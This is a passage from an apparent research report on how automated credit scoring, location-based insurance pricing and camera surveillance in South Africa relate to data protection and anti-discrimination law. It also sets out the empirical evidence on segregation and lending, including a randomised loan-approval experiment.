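The judgment of December 2023 on SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, concerned a case much like Bongani's. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted her data, and argued that it only supplied a number and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the score, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan. South African courts may consider foreign law but need not follow it. If they followed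 this reasoning and Bongani's bank had bought his score from a credit bureau, the bureau would have to comply with section 71, whatever the clerk did. A bureau could argue that a number has no legal consequences until somebody acts on it, but the court rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA.

The other judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, came in February 2025 and concerns explanations, which the next part of this section takes up.

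The United Kingdom has loosened its law. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 drops the general restriction on automated decisions and keeps a stricter rule for those that use sensitive data, such as race or health. Postcodes don't count as sensitive, so a British lender can let software decide loan applications from postcodes and incomes alone, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and have a human intervene.

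| | South Africa, section 71 | EU, Article 22 | UK, after the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
| Must involve a profile | Yes | No | No |
| Contract exception | Decision connected with a contract | Decision necessary for a contract | Needed only for sensitive data, with a substantial public interest |
| Consent exception | No | Yes, if explicit | Needed only for sensitive data, if explicit |
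| Right to human intervention | No | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes |

The EU may loosen its own rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It also proposed to specify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made it. The member states resisted, and their first draft in the Council of the EU removed the change to Article 22's structure. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

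The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, brought back a rewritten Article 22 but restored the "right not to be subject". Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that this keeps the prohibition in principle that the court endorsed in SCHUFA. He regrets that the Commission's point about contracts remains only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage. The Council also kept a sentence in that recital under which organisations with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

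None of the changes proposed in the EU's Digital Omnibus has become law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states settled their position on 21 October 2026. Final negotiations must wait until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed to the privacy parts of the package. On 19 November, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions and academics was still urging lawmakers not to weaken data protection (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

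### Does section 71 imply a right to an explanation?

An explanation can describe how a system works in general or why it reached a particular result. If a bank tells Lerato that its model considers income, debts and repayment history, it has given the general kind. To argue that the bank got her case wrong, she needs the specific kind, for instance that the bank refused her a loan because of a default recorded in 2021. POPIA never uses the word "explanation", and lawyers disagree about which kind section 71 requires, if either.

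The narrow view relies on the words "underlying logic of the automated processing". On this reading, the phrase refers to how the system works in general, so one description could serve every applicant. Parliament had required reasons for individual decisions in the credit legislation eight years earlier, and could have used similar wording here. Lenders also object that a detailed account of a model can reveal trade secrets or teach people to game it, and that even the developers of some learned models struggle to say why one applicant was turned down.

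The wider view relies on the rest of the sentence, which says the information must be enough for a person to make representations about the decision. Nobody can do that without knowing roughly what counted against them. The text also refers to the processing of information relating to that person, which suggests that a general explanation would not be enough. Novazi also relies on section 32 of the Constitution, which gives everyone access to information that another person holds if they need it to exercise or protect a right.

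*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports the wider view. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase very close to POPIA's. The court held that the credit assessor must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The assessor must show any trade secrets to the court or regulator, which then decides what the person may see.

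The wider view is more convincing, because information that is too general to support a representation is not "sufficient" for one, but it would help fewer people than the debate suggests. It would help Lerato, but not Faizel if the bank met his request, or Bongani if the clerk was really involved. Novazi recommends that Parliament write an explicit right into POPIA, along with independent audits.

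### Reasons under credit and administrative law

Bongani and Lerato have a simpler option. Section 62 of the National Credit Act of 2005 entitles consumers to ask a lender for its dominant reason, in writing, for refusing them credit, offering a lower credit limit than they applied for, refusing to raise a limit or refusing to renew a credit card. If an adverse record from a credit bureau led to the decision, the lender must also give the bureau's name and contact details so that the consumer can check the record. These rules apply whether or not the decision was automated.

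A lender can arguably meet a request for the dominant reason by saying "Your score was too low", which tells the applicant almost nothing. If the applicant has a thin credit file, the lender may also see no need to name the bureau, because a lack of records is not obviously an "adverse" record. Section 62 does not cover price either, so Faizel cannot use it to ask why he pays 24 percent. This leaves him without a clear right to reasons under either statute.

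A person turned down by a government department can use administrative law instead. Under the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000, people have 90 days after learning of a decision that harms their rights to ask for written reasons. If the department doesn't answer, a court presumes that it had no good reason. A department whose software acts alone might argue that no official made a decision, relying on the Constitutional Court's doubt in the *Rahube* case, where a statute converted property titles without an official's decision. That would be a bold argument, since officials choose the rules that the software applies.

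### The equality test

An organisation can follow section 71 to the letter and still discriminate. That is a matter for section 9 of the Constitution, which forbids the state and private parties to discriminate unfairly, directly or indirectly, on grounds that include race, colour, ethnic or social origin, gender, age and language. In *Harksen v Lane* (1997), the Constitutional Court set out the questions for a court to ask about a law or other state action:

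1. Does it treat groups of people differently, and if so, is there a rational link to a legitimate government purpose? Without such a link it is invalid.
2. Does the difference amount to discrimination? On a listed ground such as race, it does. On any other ground, it does only if the ground could impair people's dignity or harm them in a comparably serious way.
3. Is the discrimination unfair? On a listed ground, the court presumes so, and the other side must prove that it is fair. On an unlisted ground, the complainant must prove unfairness. The court looks mainly at the effect on the people concerned, including whether their group has suffered in the past.
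4. If it is unfair, does the Constitution's general clause on limiting rights justify it?

Discrimination can therefore be lawful. Harksen, the wife of an insolvent businessman, challenged a law that put her property under the control of his trustees, and lost. The majority found that the law discriminated against her on a ground the constitution of the time did not list, but that the discrimination was not unfair.

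The court applied the test to a proxy for race a few months later, in *City Council of Pretoria v Walker* (1998). The city charged residents of its formerly white suburbs for metered electricity and water, and charged residents of two black townships a flat rate. It sued only suburban debtors. The council argued that it was distinguishing between areas, not races. The court held that apartheid had made the areas racial, so treating them differently was indirect racial discrimination, whatever the council intended. It accepted the flat rate as a fair interim measure while the townships lacked meters, but found the selective lawsuits unfair. A credit model that gives lower scores to residents of a former township raises the same question of indirect discrimination.

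Claims against lenders and other private parties normally go through the Equality Act, formally the Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act of 2000. The complainant must first make out a case that is valid on its face. The respondent must then prove that the discrimination didn't happen or that it was fair. The law presumes that discrimination on a listed ground is unfair unless the respondent proves it fair. The Act gives "red-lining" on the grounds of race and social status as an example of a practice that may be unfair.

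A lender would have a real defence, because the Equality Court, in judging fairness, considers whether the respondent distinguishes between people by objective criteria intrinsic to the activity, and the risk of default is intrinsic to lending. An accurate model therefore helps the lender's case but doesn't decide it. The court must also weigh whether the discrimination is systemic, the complainant's position in society, and whether the lender could have achieved its purpose by less disadvantageous means. This last factor makes the research on less discriminatory models legally important, because a lender will struggle to prove fairness if it could have trained an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups and never looked for one.

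Courts have already applied the Act to a formula. Police in the Western Cape used one to work out how many officers each station needed, and some poor black areas with very high murder rates got fewer officers per resident than wealthy suburbs. In 2018 the Equality Court in Cape Town found that the allocation discriminated unfairly on the basis of race and poverty. The complainants could show the disparity because station-level figures were available. A bank's customer normally has no comparable figures, and the presumption of unfairness helps only those who can first show a difference.

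### Scoring models under the National Credit Act

Section 61 of the National Credit Act applies these rules to lending. It forbids lenders to discriminate unfairly, directly or indirectly, when they assess an applicant, refuse credit, set its cost, enforce a debt or report someone to a bureau. Faizel's rights are strongest under this section. Nobody has to tell him why his loan is expensive, but if the reason is indirect racial discrimination that the bank cannot show to be fair, the price is unlawful. He can go to the Equality Court himself or complain to the National Credit Regulator, which must refer the case there if it seems valid.

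The section also lets lenders choose their own scoring method to manage and price risk, as long as it is not founded on a statistical analysis that categorises risk by a prohibited ground. This plainly excludes a model that uses race as an input, but it is less clear whether it excludes one that learns from postcodes. On a narrow reading, the basis of that model's analysis is location, which is not on the Constitution's list of grounds. In the light of *Walker*, however, location in a segregated country can amount to race. Even on the narrow reading, the general ban on indirect discrimination would still apply, but the dispute would return to whether the discrimination was fair, and there the lender can point to the risk of default.

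### Remedial measures and race data

Some technical corrections need a model or a cut-off that takes race into account. Section 9(2) of the Constitution can permit them because it allows measures designed to protect or advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. In *Minister of Finance v Van Heerden* (2004), a dispute over pension contributions for members of Parliament, the Constitutional Court held that such measures are not presumed unfair. To qualify, a measure must target a disadvantaged group, be designed to protect or advance that group, and promote equality in the longer run. Under the Equality Act, too, such measures are not unfair discrimination.

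A South African bank could plausibly argue that the law lets it use a more lenient cut-off for black African applicants. The section 61 rule on models appears to forbid this, but it refers to grounds of *unfair* discrimination, and a genuine remedial measure is not unfair. The argument is much stronger than it would be in the United States, where Ho and Xiang concluded that separate cut-offs would break the law. The bank would still have to show that the policy really advances its customers, and lending to people who will probably default could fail that condition.

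Checking a model for racial bias requires race data, but section 26 of POPIA prohibits processing information about a person's race or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Section 27 allows it with consent, where it is necessary for a legal right or obligation, or for statistics or research under certain conditions. Section 29 adds an exception for race, which refers to identifying people where that is essential and to complying with laws and measures that advance disadvantaged people.

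None of these exceptions mentions testing software for bias. A bank can argue that it has to measure bias to meet its legal obligation not to discriminate, and this seems right. But a cautious compliance officer may still decide that collecting no data on race is safer. Inferring race from surnames and suburbs doesn't avoid the rule, since an inferred race is also information about race. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias when strictly necessary, and Barczentewicz reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to extend this to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk class. A similar provision in POPIA would remove this excuse for not testing.

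### National AI policy

South Africa has no AI statute and, as of December 2026, no national AI policy, not even a draft. The cabinet approved a draft for public comment in late March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal after confirming that its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) describes the sources as AI hallucinations and dates the formal withdrawal to 12 June.

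The replacement is late. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the new draft is due before the cabinet by March 2027, and that the public can comment only after that. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 24 November that the officials redrafting the policy told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it. MPs are now considering a dedicated AI Act.

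## What maps and location-based systems show

An address can indicate a person's race only where people of different races still live apart. In South Africa many do, although an address in a township is a much stronger indicator than one in a mixed suburb. Insurers and security companies run systems that act on location, but there is much less evidence about those systems than about residential segregation.

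### How much an address reveals

South Africa's national statistics office, Stats SA, measures segregation with Theil's entropy index, usually written H. Entropy measures how mixed a population is. It is zero when everyone belongs to one group and highest when all groups are the same size. The index, as *Entropy and the City* (2024) explains, compares the mix in each neighbourhood with the mix in the whole city:

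H = Σ (tᵢ/T) × (E − Eᵢ)/E

Here E is the city's entropy, Eᵢ is the entropy of neighbourhood i, and tᵢ/T is that neighbourhood's share of the city's population. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share. H is 0 if every neighbourhood has the same mix as the city, and 1 if every neighbourhood contains a single group.

H also measures how strong a proxy neighbourhood is for race, because it equals the share of the uncertainty about a resident's race that knowing the neighbourhood removes. Suppose a city has two equally large groups and two equally large neighbourhoods, one 90 percent first group and the other 90 percent second group. Someone guessing a resident's race would be right half the time without the address and 90 percent of the time with it. H for this city is 0.53.

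Stats SA's *Mapping diversity* uses Detroit as a benchmark for segregation in the 2011 South African census. Detroit, the most segregated city in the United States at the 2000 census, scored 0.483. Among South Africa's six largest municipalities, Nelson Mandela Bay, which includes Port Elizabeth, was the most segregated and Johannesburg the least.

More recent figures exist for Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg and Pretoria, but they come from surveys. *Segregation and socio-economic sorting in Gauteng*, by the provincial research institute GCRO, combined three surveys from 2014 to 2021, with about 80 respondents in each ward. It used entropy to measure each ward's diversity, as a percentage of the maximum for four groups. Wards that scored below 15 percent and had household incomes under R10,000 a month were mostly in townships, including Soweto, Tembisa and Mamelodi. A few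 rich suburbs, mainly in north-western Johannesburg and southern Tshwane, scored above 60 percent.

On this measure, a ward below 15 percent must have about 95 percent or more of its residents in one group, while in a ward above 60 percent no group can exceed about 75 percent. An address in Soweto therefore indicates that a resident is black African almost as reliably as the old race code did, but an address in one of the mixed suburbs leaves doubt about the resident's race. A model that gives township addresses lower scores will affect black Africans almost exclusively, though it will miss those who have moved to the suburbs.

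*Microscale segregation patterns in Gauteng and its implications for spatial transformation* argues that diversity at the city scale masks separation at the neighbourhood scale. GCRO also used privately sourced population estimates by race for hexagons 400 metres across. A lender or insurer could presumably buy similar data.

Scholars agree that segregation has fallen since 1994 but disagree about how much. In *How black upward mobility fast-tracked racial desegregation in Johannesburg*, Crankshaw uses censuses from 1996 to 2011 to argue that the formerly white suburbs have changed much more than is commonly accepted. In *Continuity or change?* (2025), Visagie, Turok and Scheba attribute most of the decline in Cape Town to growth in the city's black African population, and find that former white suburbs are changing slowly and historic townships remain predominantly black. The two accounts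 are compatible because black people with better-paid jobs moved into some suburbs, while hardly any people of other races moved into the townships.

Jana and Ranchhod (2025), in *Spatial inertia and the racial stratification of housing wealth*, followed the same people from 2008 to 2017. They report that more than 90 percent of people from the groups apartheid disadvantaged still live in the areas designated for them. But the study sorts places into four settlement types, and one of them, "urban formal", includes both suburbs and formal townships, so a family that moved from Soweto to a rich suburb would count as having stayed in the same type of area. Even within "urban formal" areas, the average home occupied by white people would have rented for R9,424 a month in 2017, compared with R1,627 for the average home occupied by black Africans.

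### A satellite map of townships and suburbs

The census also groups townships with wealthy suburbs. Stats SA divides the country into 103,576 small areas, typically of 100 to 250 households, and gives each a land use such as farm, industrial or "formal residential". Townships count as formal residential because apartheid planners laid them out as grids of small, uniform plots. A map based on this category therefore doesn't show the boundary that the Group Areas Act enforced.

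Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*, set out to restore it. They collected 6,768 satellite images of South Africa from 2006 to 2017 and labelled the 550 that cover the country in 2011. Every pixel, which represents ten metres on the ground, belongs to one of four classes:

- wealthy neighbourhoods, meaning suburbs, smallholdings and farmhouses
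- non-wealthy neighbourhoods, meaning townships, informal settlements, villages and collective living quarters
- non-residential buildings
- background, meaning land without buildings

To separate townships from suburbs, the team listed 1,655 places that the census classified as formal residential. Ten graduate students, who between them had grown up in all nine provinces, reviewed the whole list and often phoned relatives to check. The team labelled a place a township if three students said it was one, or if one student did and Wikipedia or a similar source agreed. The most likely mistake was labelling a township as a suburb, because the students had to remember what each place was like in 2011 and Wikipedia's list is incomplete.

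The team then drew a circle about the size of a suburban house and yard around each of the 12.5 million buildings on a map made by the state electricity company and a government research council. They gave each circle the class of the area it stood in and labeled everything outside the circles as background.

Sefala and colleagues used these labels to train a U-Net, a type of neural network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They also used its errors to improve the labels:

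| Labels used for training | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Census land use only, 12 classes | 61% | 0.02 |
| Land use and buildings, 12 classes | 92.9% | 0.63 |
| Land use and buildings, 4 classes | 96.1% | 0.76 |

Kappa corrects accuracy for lucky guesses. It is the gain in accuracy over chance, divided by the largest possible gain. The correction matters because most of South Africa is empty land. In the last row, chance alone would have classified about 84 percent of the pixels correctly, so 96.1 percent is a good result but less remarkable than it looks. The first model had learned little more than that most land is farmland.

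In a harder test, the model was trained on eight provinces and applied to the ninth. Accuracy was between 81 and 86 percent, on images chosen to contain less empty land, and kappa averaged 0.77. Townships and suburbs evidently look different in much the same way all over the country. However, the labels record wealth and planning history and contain no data on race. They also treat a whole township as non-wealthy, including its rich households.

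The team's attempt to measure change is much weaker. They ran the model on 2017 images of Gauteng and estimated that about 60 percent of newly developed land had become wealthy housing and about 30 percent non-wealthy housing. But they had no 2017 labels to check this against, and the images differed in resolution. In the same exercise, only about 45 percent of the pixels in wealthy areas were still classified as wealthy six years later. Suburbs don't change that fast, so much of the measured change is probably error.

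Sefala and colleagues foresaw that insurers could use such images to charge marginalised areas more, and that lenders could use them to decide on loans, so they release the data only on request and for non-commercial use. This restriction cannot stop a company from building its own version, because the method relies on a standard type of network. DAIR, the research institute where Sefala and Gebru work, has since published a map on which people can report a wrongly labelled neighbourhood. It lists press coverage but no later studies that use the data.

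### Insurance priced by address

The maps show that a company can use location as a strong proxy for race, even without census data. To establish whether a particular model uses this proxy, or how much anyone pays as a result, researchers need to examine the model's inputs or its prices.

Insurers are fairly open about what they use to set car premiums. In Daily Maverick's *Why vehicle insurance premiums differ from one person to the next* (2026), Ernest North, a co-founder of the South African insurer Naked, says insurers estimate how likely a customer is to claim and how much the claim would cost. The article lists factors including the driver's age, claims history and where the car is kept overnight, and adds that insurers may also use credit records. *How Much Does Car Insurance Cost?*, from another insurer, Pineapple, says that crime, traffic and weather in an area affect the premium.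 According to iAfrica, a report by the Financial Sector Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial companies treat customers, found that 8 percent of insurers used AI, against 52 percent of banks. Most of this pricing therefore probably relies on conventional statistics, which can penalise a township just as AI can.

Evidence on South African car insurance prices is anecdotal. In 2019 an insurer advertised on Twitter that "Buhle" paid R702 a month for a new Volkswagen Polo. A user named Phumudzo replied that Buhle was probably white, because the same insurer had quoted R2,300 for a 2015 model. HeraldLIVE's *Is race a factor in insurance?* (2019) pointed out that insurers don't list race among the factors they admit to using, but they do list home area, and some of the riskiest areas remain mostly black. It also named age, sex, marital status and past claims as possible reasons for the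 difference, and two quotes are not enough to separate the effects of these factors from that of the address.

In 2017, Vuyo Jack, an advocate, tried to insure a house worth R5 million in the township of KwaNobuhle, and the insurer iWyze turned him down. *House insurance row* (Mphande, 2017) reports Jack's account that the company told him he lived in a high-risk area. iWyze apologised and blamed a discrepancy in the valuation, so the reason for the refusal remains in dispute.

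Britain and the United States have better evidence. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, matched 6.1 million car policies to census data on small areas, using records that the UK's financial regulator obtained from insurers. Insurers had told the regulator that they neither collected nor used data on ethnicity, but premiums were higher where more residents came from ethnic minorities. In Luton, where minorities are 43 percent of the population, the gap was almost £300. It fell to £28, on a premium of £627, once the researchers adjusted for expected claims, the customer's age and a few other factors. The expected claims came from the insurers' models, so the adjustment would also have hidden any bias in those models. Actual claims generally followed the same pattern, which makes a large hidden bias less likely.

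For *Redlined*, a report by the campaign group Consumer Federation of America, Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues (2026) bought 216,151 test quotes for home insurance in nearly 33,000 American ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary house, cover and credit score, so only the location varied. Premiums were 16 percent higher where black households were the largest group and 30 percent higher where Hispanic households were. After adjustment for the state, environmental risk, the age and density of housing, and the number and cost of claims, gaps of 10 and 11 percent remained. Cornelissen and colleagues suspect racial bias, but the adjustments use area averages, which are cruder than the British data on individual policies. Some of the remaining gap could be risk that the averages miss.

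No comparable South African study appears to exist. TopAuto's *What the average person pays for car insurance in South Africa* gives average premiums by province. These averages are far too broad to distinguish a township from the suburb next to it, and they do not compare equivalent drivers and cars. A consumer group could copy the American method cheaply by requesting quotes for one car and one driver at a hundred addresses, half of them in townships, and comparing the quotes with crime figures for each police station.

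Even a clear gap would not settle the legal question, because insurers, like lenders, can argue under the Equality Act that it reflects risk. Van Eck and Huneberg (2023) note that actuarial evidence can support that defence. They also find that South African law lacks specific oversight of how insurers use big data, so nobody routinely checks whether the evidence supports the price.

### Camera networks in Johannesburg's suburbs

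Surveillance cameras tie automated judgements to the places where they are installed. Vumacam owns the main private network, which had more than 6,600 cameras by April 2022, including over 5,000 in Johannesburg, according to Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022). Vumacam rents the video to security companies and the police. It first installed cameras in affluent suburbs and business districts, where customers would pay for them, while Soweto had none.

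One part of the system learns what is normal for each camera from 100 hours of its footage, then flags unusual behaviour. Customers can add fixed rules, such as a zone where no car should stop. Vumacam's chief executive, Ricky Croock, told the World Economic Forum (2019) that the software filters out 95 percent of footage and that clients decide whether to send a vehicle. In one control room, the Pulitzer Center's reporters saw alerts for a man running, a woman standing in a hall texting and a woman walking too close to a car. The operator dismissed all three. Because a person reviews the alerts, section 71 would probably not apply.

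Another part of the system reads number plates and compares them with lists of wanted vehicles. Security companies can add a plate to a shared list without reporting a crime to the police. Vumacam says the system deletes the entry after 48 hours if it has no police case number. This rule does not apply to the private lists that each company keeps, so a guard could stop a car because of an entry that nobody had checked.

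Vumacam credits its cameras with helping to intercept 97 vehicles and arrest 85 people in the Sandton business district in seven months. The company did not know how many of those arrested were convicted, and the figures don't show how many arrests would have happened without the cameras. A residents' representative in Craighall Park, an early customer, believed the cameras deterred crime but admitted that this would be hard to prove.

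The charge of racial targeting comes mainly from the researcher Michael Kwet. Vice's *Smart CCTV Networks Are Driving an AI-Powered Apartheid in South Africa* warns that such systems allow people of colour to be "watched, flagged, policed, and intimidated". Kwet later compared the cameras to the passbooks that black people had to carry in white areas. In 2019 Vumacam denied profiling poor black people as criminals and said that its street cameras did not use facial recognition (Mungadze, 2019, *Vumacam defends Joburg smart camera network*). In 2022 a company spokesperson told the Pulitzer Center that comparisons with passbooks "purposefully attempt to mislead the public".

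The software could produce unequal results without anyone intending them. In a suburb where residents drive, it may treat walking as unusual, and many of the people on foot there are probably black workers travelling to and from jobs in other people's houses. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require counts of alerts, dismissals and stops by race, which the Pulitzer Center's investigation does not include. The investigation does document who pays for the cameras and where they are, which is enough to show that rich suburbs monitor the people passing through them and that those people have little say in it.

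IT News Africa (2024) reported that the network had expanded to eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. The Johannesburg Roads Agency is the only public body known to have resisted. It refused permission for more camera poles, saying Vumacam would spy on the public. Vumacam took the agency to court and won. The judge held that the agency's job was to protect the roads, not human rights, and left open whether the cameras infringed anyone's privacy.

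## What lending data and experiments show

Evidence on lending is better than evidence on insurance or camera surveillance because a South African lender let two economists randomise some of its approvals in 2004. The experiment shows what happened to people the lender's rules would have rejected. Evidence on race is much scarcer, although the law requires mortgage lenders to count their applicants by race.

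### How a lender scores an applicant

Kelly-Louw (2015) explains in *Die 2014 Kreditinligting Amnestie Regulasies* that the National Credit Act requires lenders to check whether applicants can afford a loan and how they have repaid earlier debts. Lenders assess affordability mostly from payslips and bank transactions, and they get the repayment history from a credit bureau.

The Act lets a bureau record a person's credit applications, loans, income, debts, education, jobs, and past and current addresses. The file therefore already contains addresses, which can reveal information about race. Each account also has a payment profile, a row of numbers showing how many months the person took to pay and which instalments they missed. Under the retention rules reproduced by acts.co.za, a bureau can show this profile for five years, but can show a label such as "slow paying" for one year at most.

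Each bureau turns the file into a score by its own method. Kelly-Louw notes that the same person can get different ratings from different bureaux, and that it isn't always clear how a bureau arrived at its rating. The lender then adds its own information. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment at a lender that used a central model to screen out the worst applicants and recommend a decision on the rest. Branch staff made the final decision. The bureau's scale ran from 300 to over 850, and the lender rarely accepted anyone below 600. Having an ordinary bureau score at all raised the chance of approval by 19 percent among applicants with the same internal score, branch and month.

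According to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply by the financial conduct regulator, the FSCA, to an international consultation, conventional machine learning is still the main form of AI in the South African financial sector, and credit scoring is one of its uses. The earlier figure for AI use by banks comes from the regulators' 2024 survey, which Hlophe and Mabetha (2025) describe in *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector*. According to Moonstone's *FSCA and PA publish comprehensive study into AI use in financial sector*, 10.6 percent of the roughly 2,100 institutions that answered used AI. The survey counted AI used for any purpose, so these figures don't show how many lenders score applicants with it.

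### Who has a usable record, and who is refused

Eighty20 (2026), a consultancy that analyses credit bureau data, reports that the number of people with credit and the amount they owe both grew in the first quarter of 2026, with personal loans growing especially fast. TransUnion's *South Africa Industry Insights Report* (2026) describes a market splitting into segments, in which borrowers rely more on short-term and higher-risk products. This split seems similar to the two credit markets the government described in 2004, though neither report measures it by race.

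The number of people with bad credit records has long been large. In March 2014 the bureaux held files on 21.71 million credit-active consumers, of whom 9.60 million had impaired records. A record counts as impaired if, for example, one account is at least three months in arrears. None of the people with impaired records has a thin file in the sense used here, because lenders have plenty of information about them, but that information counts against them. Both figures exclude people who have never borrowed from a formal lender.

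Default rates among young people fell in early 2026, while youth unemployment stood at 40.6 percent. A bureau executive quoted in Experian's *What declining youth defaults tell us about South Africa's economy* (2026) called the fall in defaults "a hollow victory" if young people are being left out of the financial system altogether. Because of the selective labels problem, figures on borrowers alone can be misleading. The default rate falls when lenders stop accepting riskier applicants, whether or not anybody's finances have improved.

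Refusals by race should be public for home loans, at least, because the *Home Loan and Mortgage Disclosure Regulations*, made under an Act of 2000, require lenders to include in their financial statements how many applications they received, approved and declined from African, white, Indian and Coloured applicants. Anyone could use those counts to calculate each bank's refusal rate by race. However, no recent compilation appears to be readily available, and the counts would not separate applicants by income. They also leave out the unsecured loans on which poorer borrowers depend. Bureau data cannot easily fill the gap, because the Act's description of credit information does not mention race and a bureau would have to infer it.

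### Racial gaps, and what to hold constant

The best estimate of how South African lenders treat similar people of different races still comes from the 1996 study of hire purchase, which found black households 13 percent more likely to go without a loan than comparable households. The study predates the current credit law and most automated scoring. No later study appears to have used a lender's own files to measure racial gaps in approval or price.

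In Karlan and Zinman's data on 786 borderline applicants, those who were not black African were 4.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan, after adjusting for score category, income, age, sex, family circumstances and years with the employer. The standard error was 3.4 points, so the true gap could easily be zero, and part of the measured gap arose because the random draw slightly favoured black African applicants. The comparison also groups white applicants with Coloured and Indian ones, and only about 30 of the people surveyed were white. It gives no sign that this lender preferred white customers, but it is far too weak to rule that out.

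In a larger study, the choice of what to adjust for can determine whether a racial gap appears. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 black African people apply to a lender that approves 80 percent of applicants with high incomes and 40 percent of those with low incomes, regardless of race. If 800 of the white applicants and 300 of the black African applicants have high incomes, the lender approves 72 percent of the white group and 52 percent of the black African group. Adjusting for income removes this 20-percentage-point gap.

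Both answers are correct. The lender treats people with equal incomes equally, but black African applicants still get far fewer loans, partly because apartheid lowered their families' incomes. Income is a mediator, a factor on the causal path from group membership to the outcome. A researcher measuring how much the old laws still restrict credit should not adjust for income. Adjusting is right for a researcher testing whether the lender itself discriminates, because inability to repay is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

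Adjusting for address is riskier. If a lender marks down everyone in a former township, comparing applicants within the same suburb hides the penalty because they all receive it. It is better to report the gap before and after adjusting for address, which shows how much of the gap is linked to location.

Researchers need to adjust for some factors whatever question they are studying. Karlan and Zinman's sample contains many Coloured applicants because branches in Cape Town took part. If those branches were also stricter than the others, Coloured applicants would seem to fare worse because of where they applied. The branch would be a confounder, a factor that influences both the racial make-up of the sample and the outcome.

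Credit scores partly reflect the interest rates people were charged on past loans. An earlier experiment with the same lender varied interest rates, and J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that rates above the lender's standard reduced both demand and repayment. A group that has to borrow at higher rates will therefore default more often, and its scores will fall. A study that holds scores constant when comparing groups then treats the effect of those rates as the borrowers' own unreliability.

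There appears to be no public audit of how a South African scoring model treats applicants of different races. Hlophe and Mabetha suggest that lenders should tell consumers when they use AI in a credit assessment. This would help an applicant who wants to use section 71, but it would not show whether a model rejects one group more often than another.

### An experiment with rejected applicants

The lender in Karlan and Zinman's experiment made small loans to employed people on low incomes, and normally rejected about half of new applicants. Senior managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. They could not check this from the lender's records, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

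Between September and November 2004, loan officers at eight branches in and around Cape Town, Port Elizabeth and Durban sorted about 3,000 new applicants. They approved 1,405 under the normal rules, marked 705 as clearly unfit for credit, for reasons such as suspected fraud or extremely poor credit histories, and marked 787 as borderline rejections. Only the borderline group entered the experiment, and the applicants did not know about it. A computer randomly selected some of these applications for the officer to approve. The probability of selection was one half for applicants with better scores and one quarter for those with worse scores.

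The officers, whose pay depended partly on how well loans performed, did not always follow the computer's instructions. Of the 325 people it selected, only 172 got a loan, and seven of the 462 people in the comparison group also got one. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the computer selected with everyone it didn't, whether or not they borrowed. This keeps the comparison random, but the effect on people who received a loan is roughly twice the figures given below.

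Nearly all the loans ran for four months at 11.75 percent a month, charged on the original amount, so a person who borrowed R1,000 paid back R1,470. The annual rate was about 200 percent. The median loan was about R800, or 40 percent of the borrower's gross monthly income.

An independent survey firm reached 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months later. Applicants whom the computer had selected were 10.8 percentage points more likely to have a job and 7.4 points more likely to live above the poverty line, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the previous month. Everyone had been employed when they applied, so the loans probably helped people keep their jobs, for instance by paying for transport to work. Mental health got somewhat worse, mainly through stress, and most clearly among women. According to J-PAL, men reported more stress but had fewer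 symptoms of depression.

A single small loan also gave some applicants with thin credit files enough history for an ordinary credit score. About a year later, selected applicants were 7.6 percentage points more likely to have such a score, and the average among those who had one was no lower.

The lender made money as well:

| | Rejected, then approved in the experiment | Approved under the normal rules |
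|---|---|---|
| Loans | 172 | 1,405 |
| Repaid in full by May 2005 | 71.5% | 76.4% |
| Repaid in full, lower credit scores | 75.3% | 69.2% |
| Repaid in full, higher credit scores | 67.8% | 78.3% |
| Profit per loan after staff costs | R201 | R284 |

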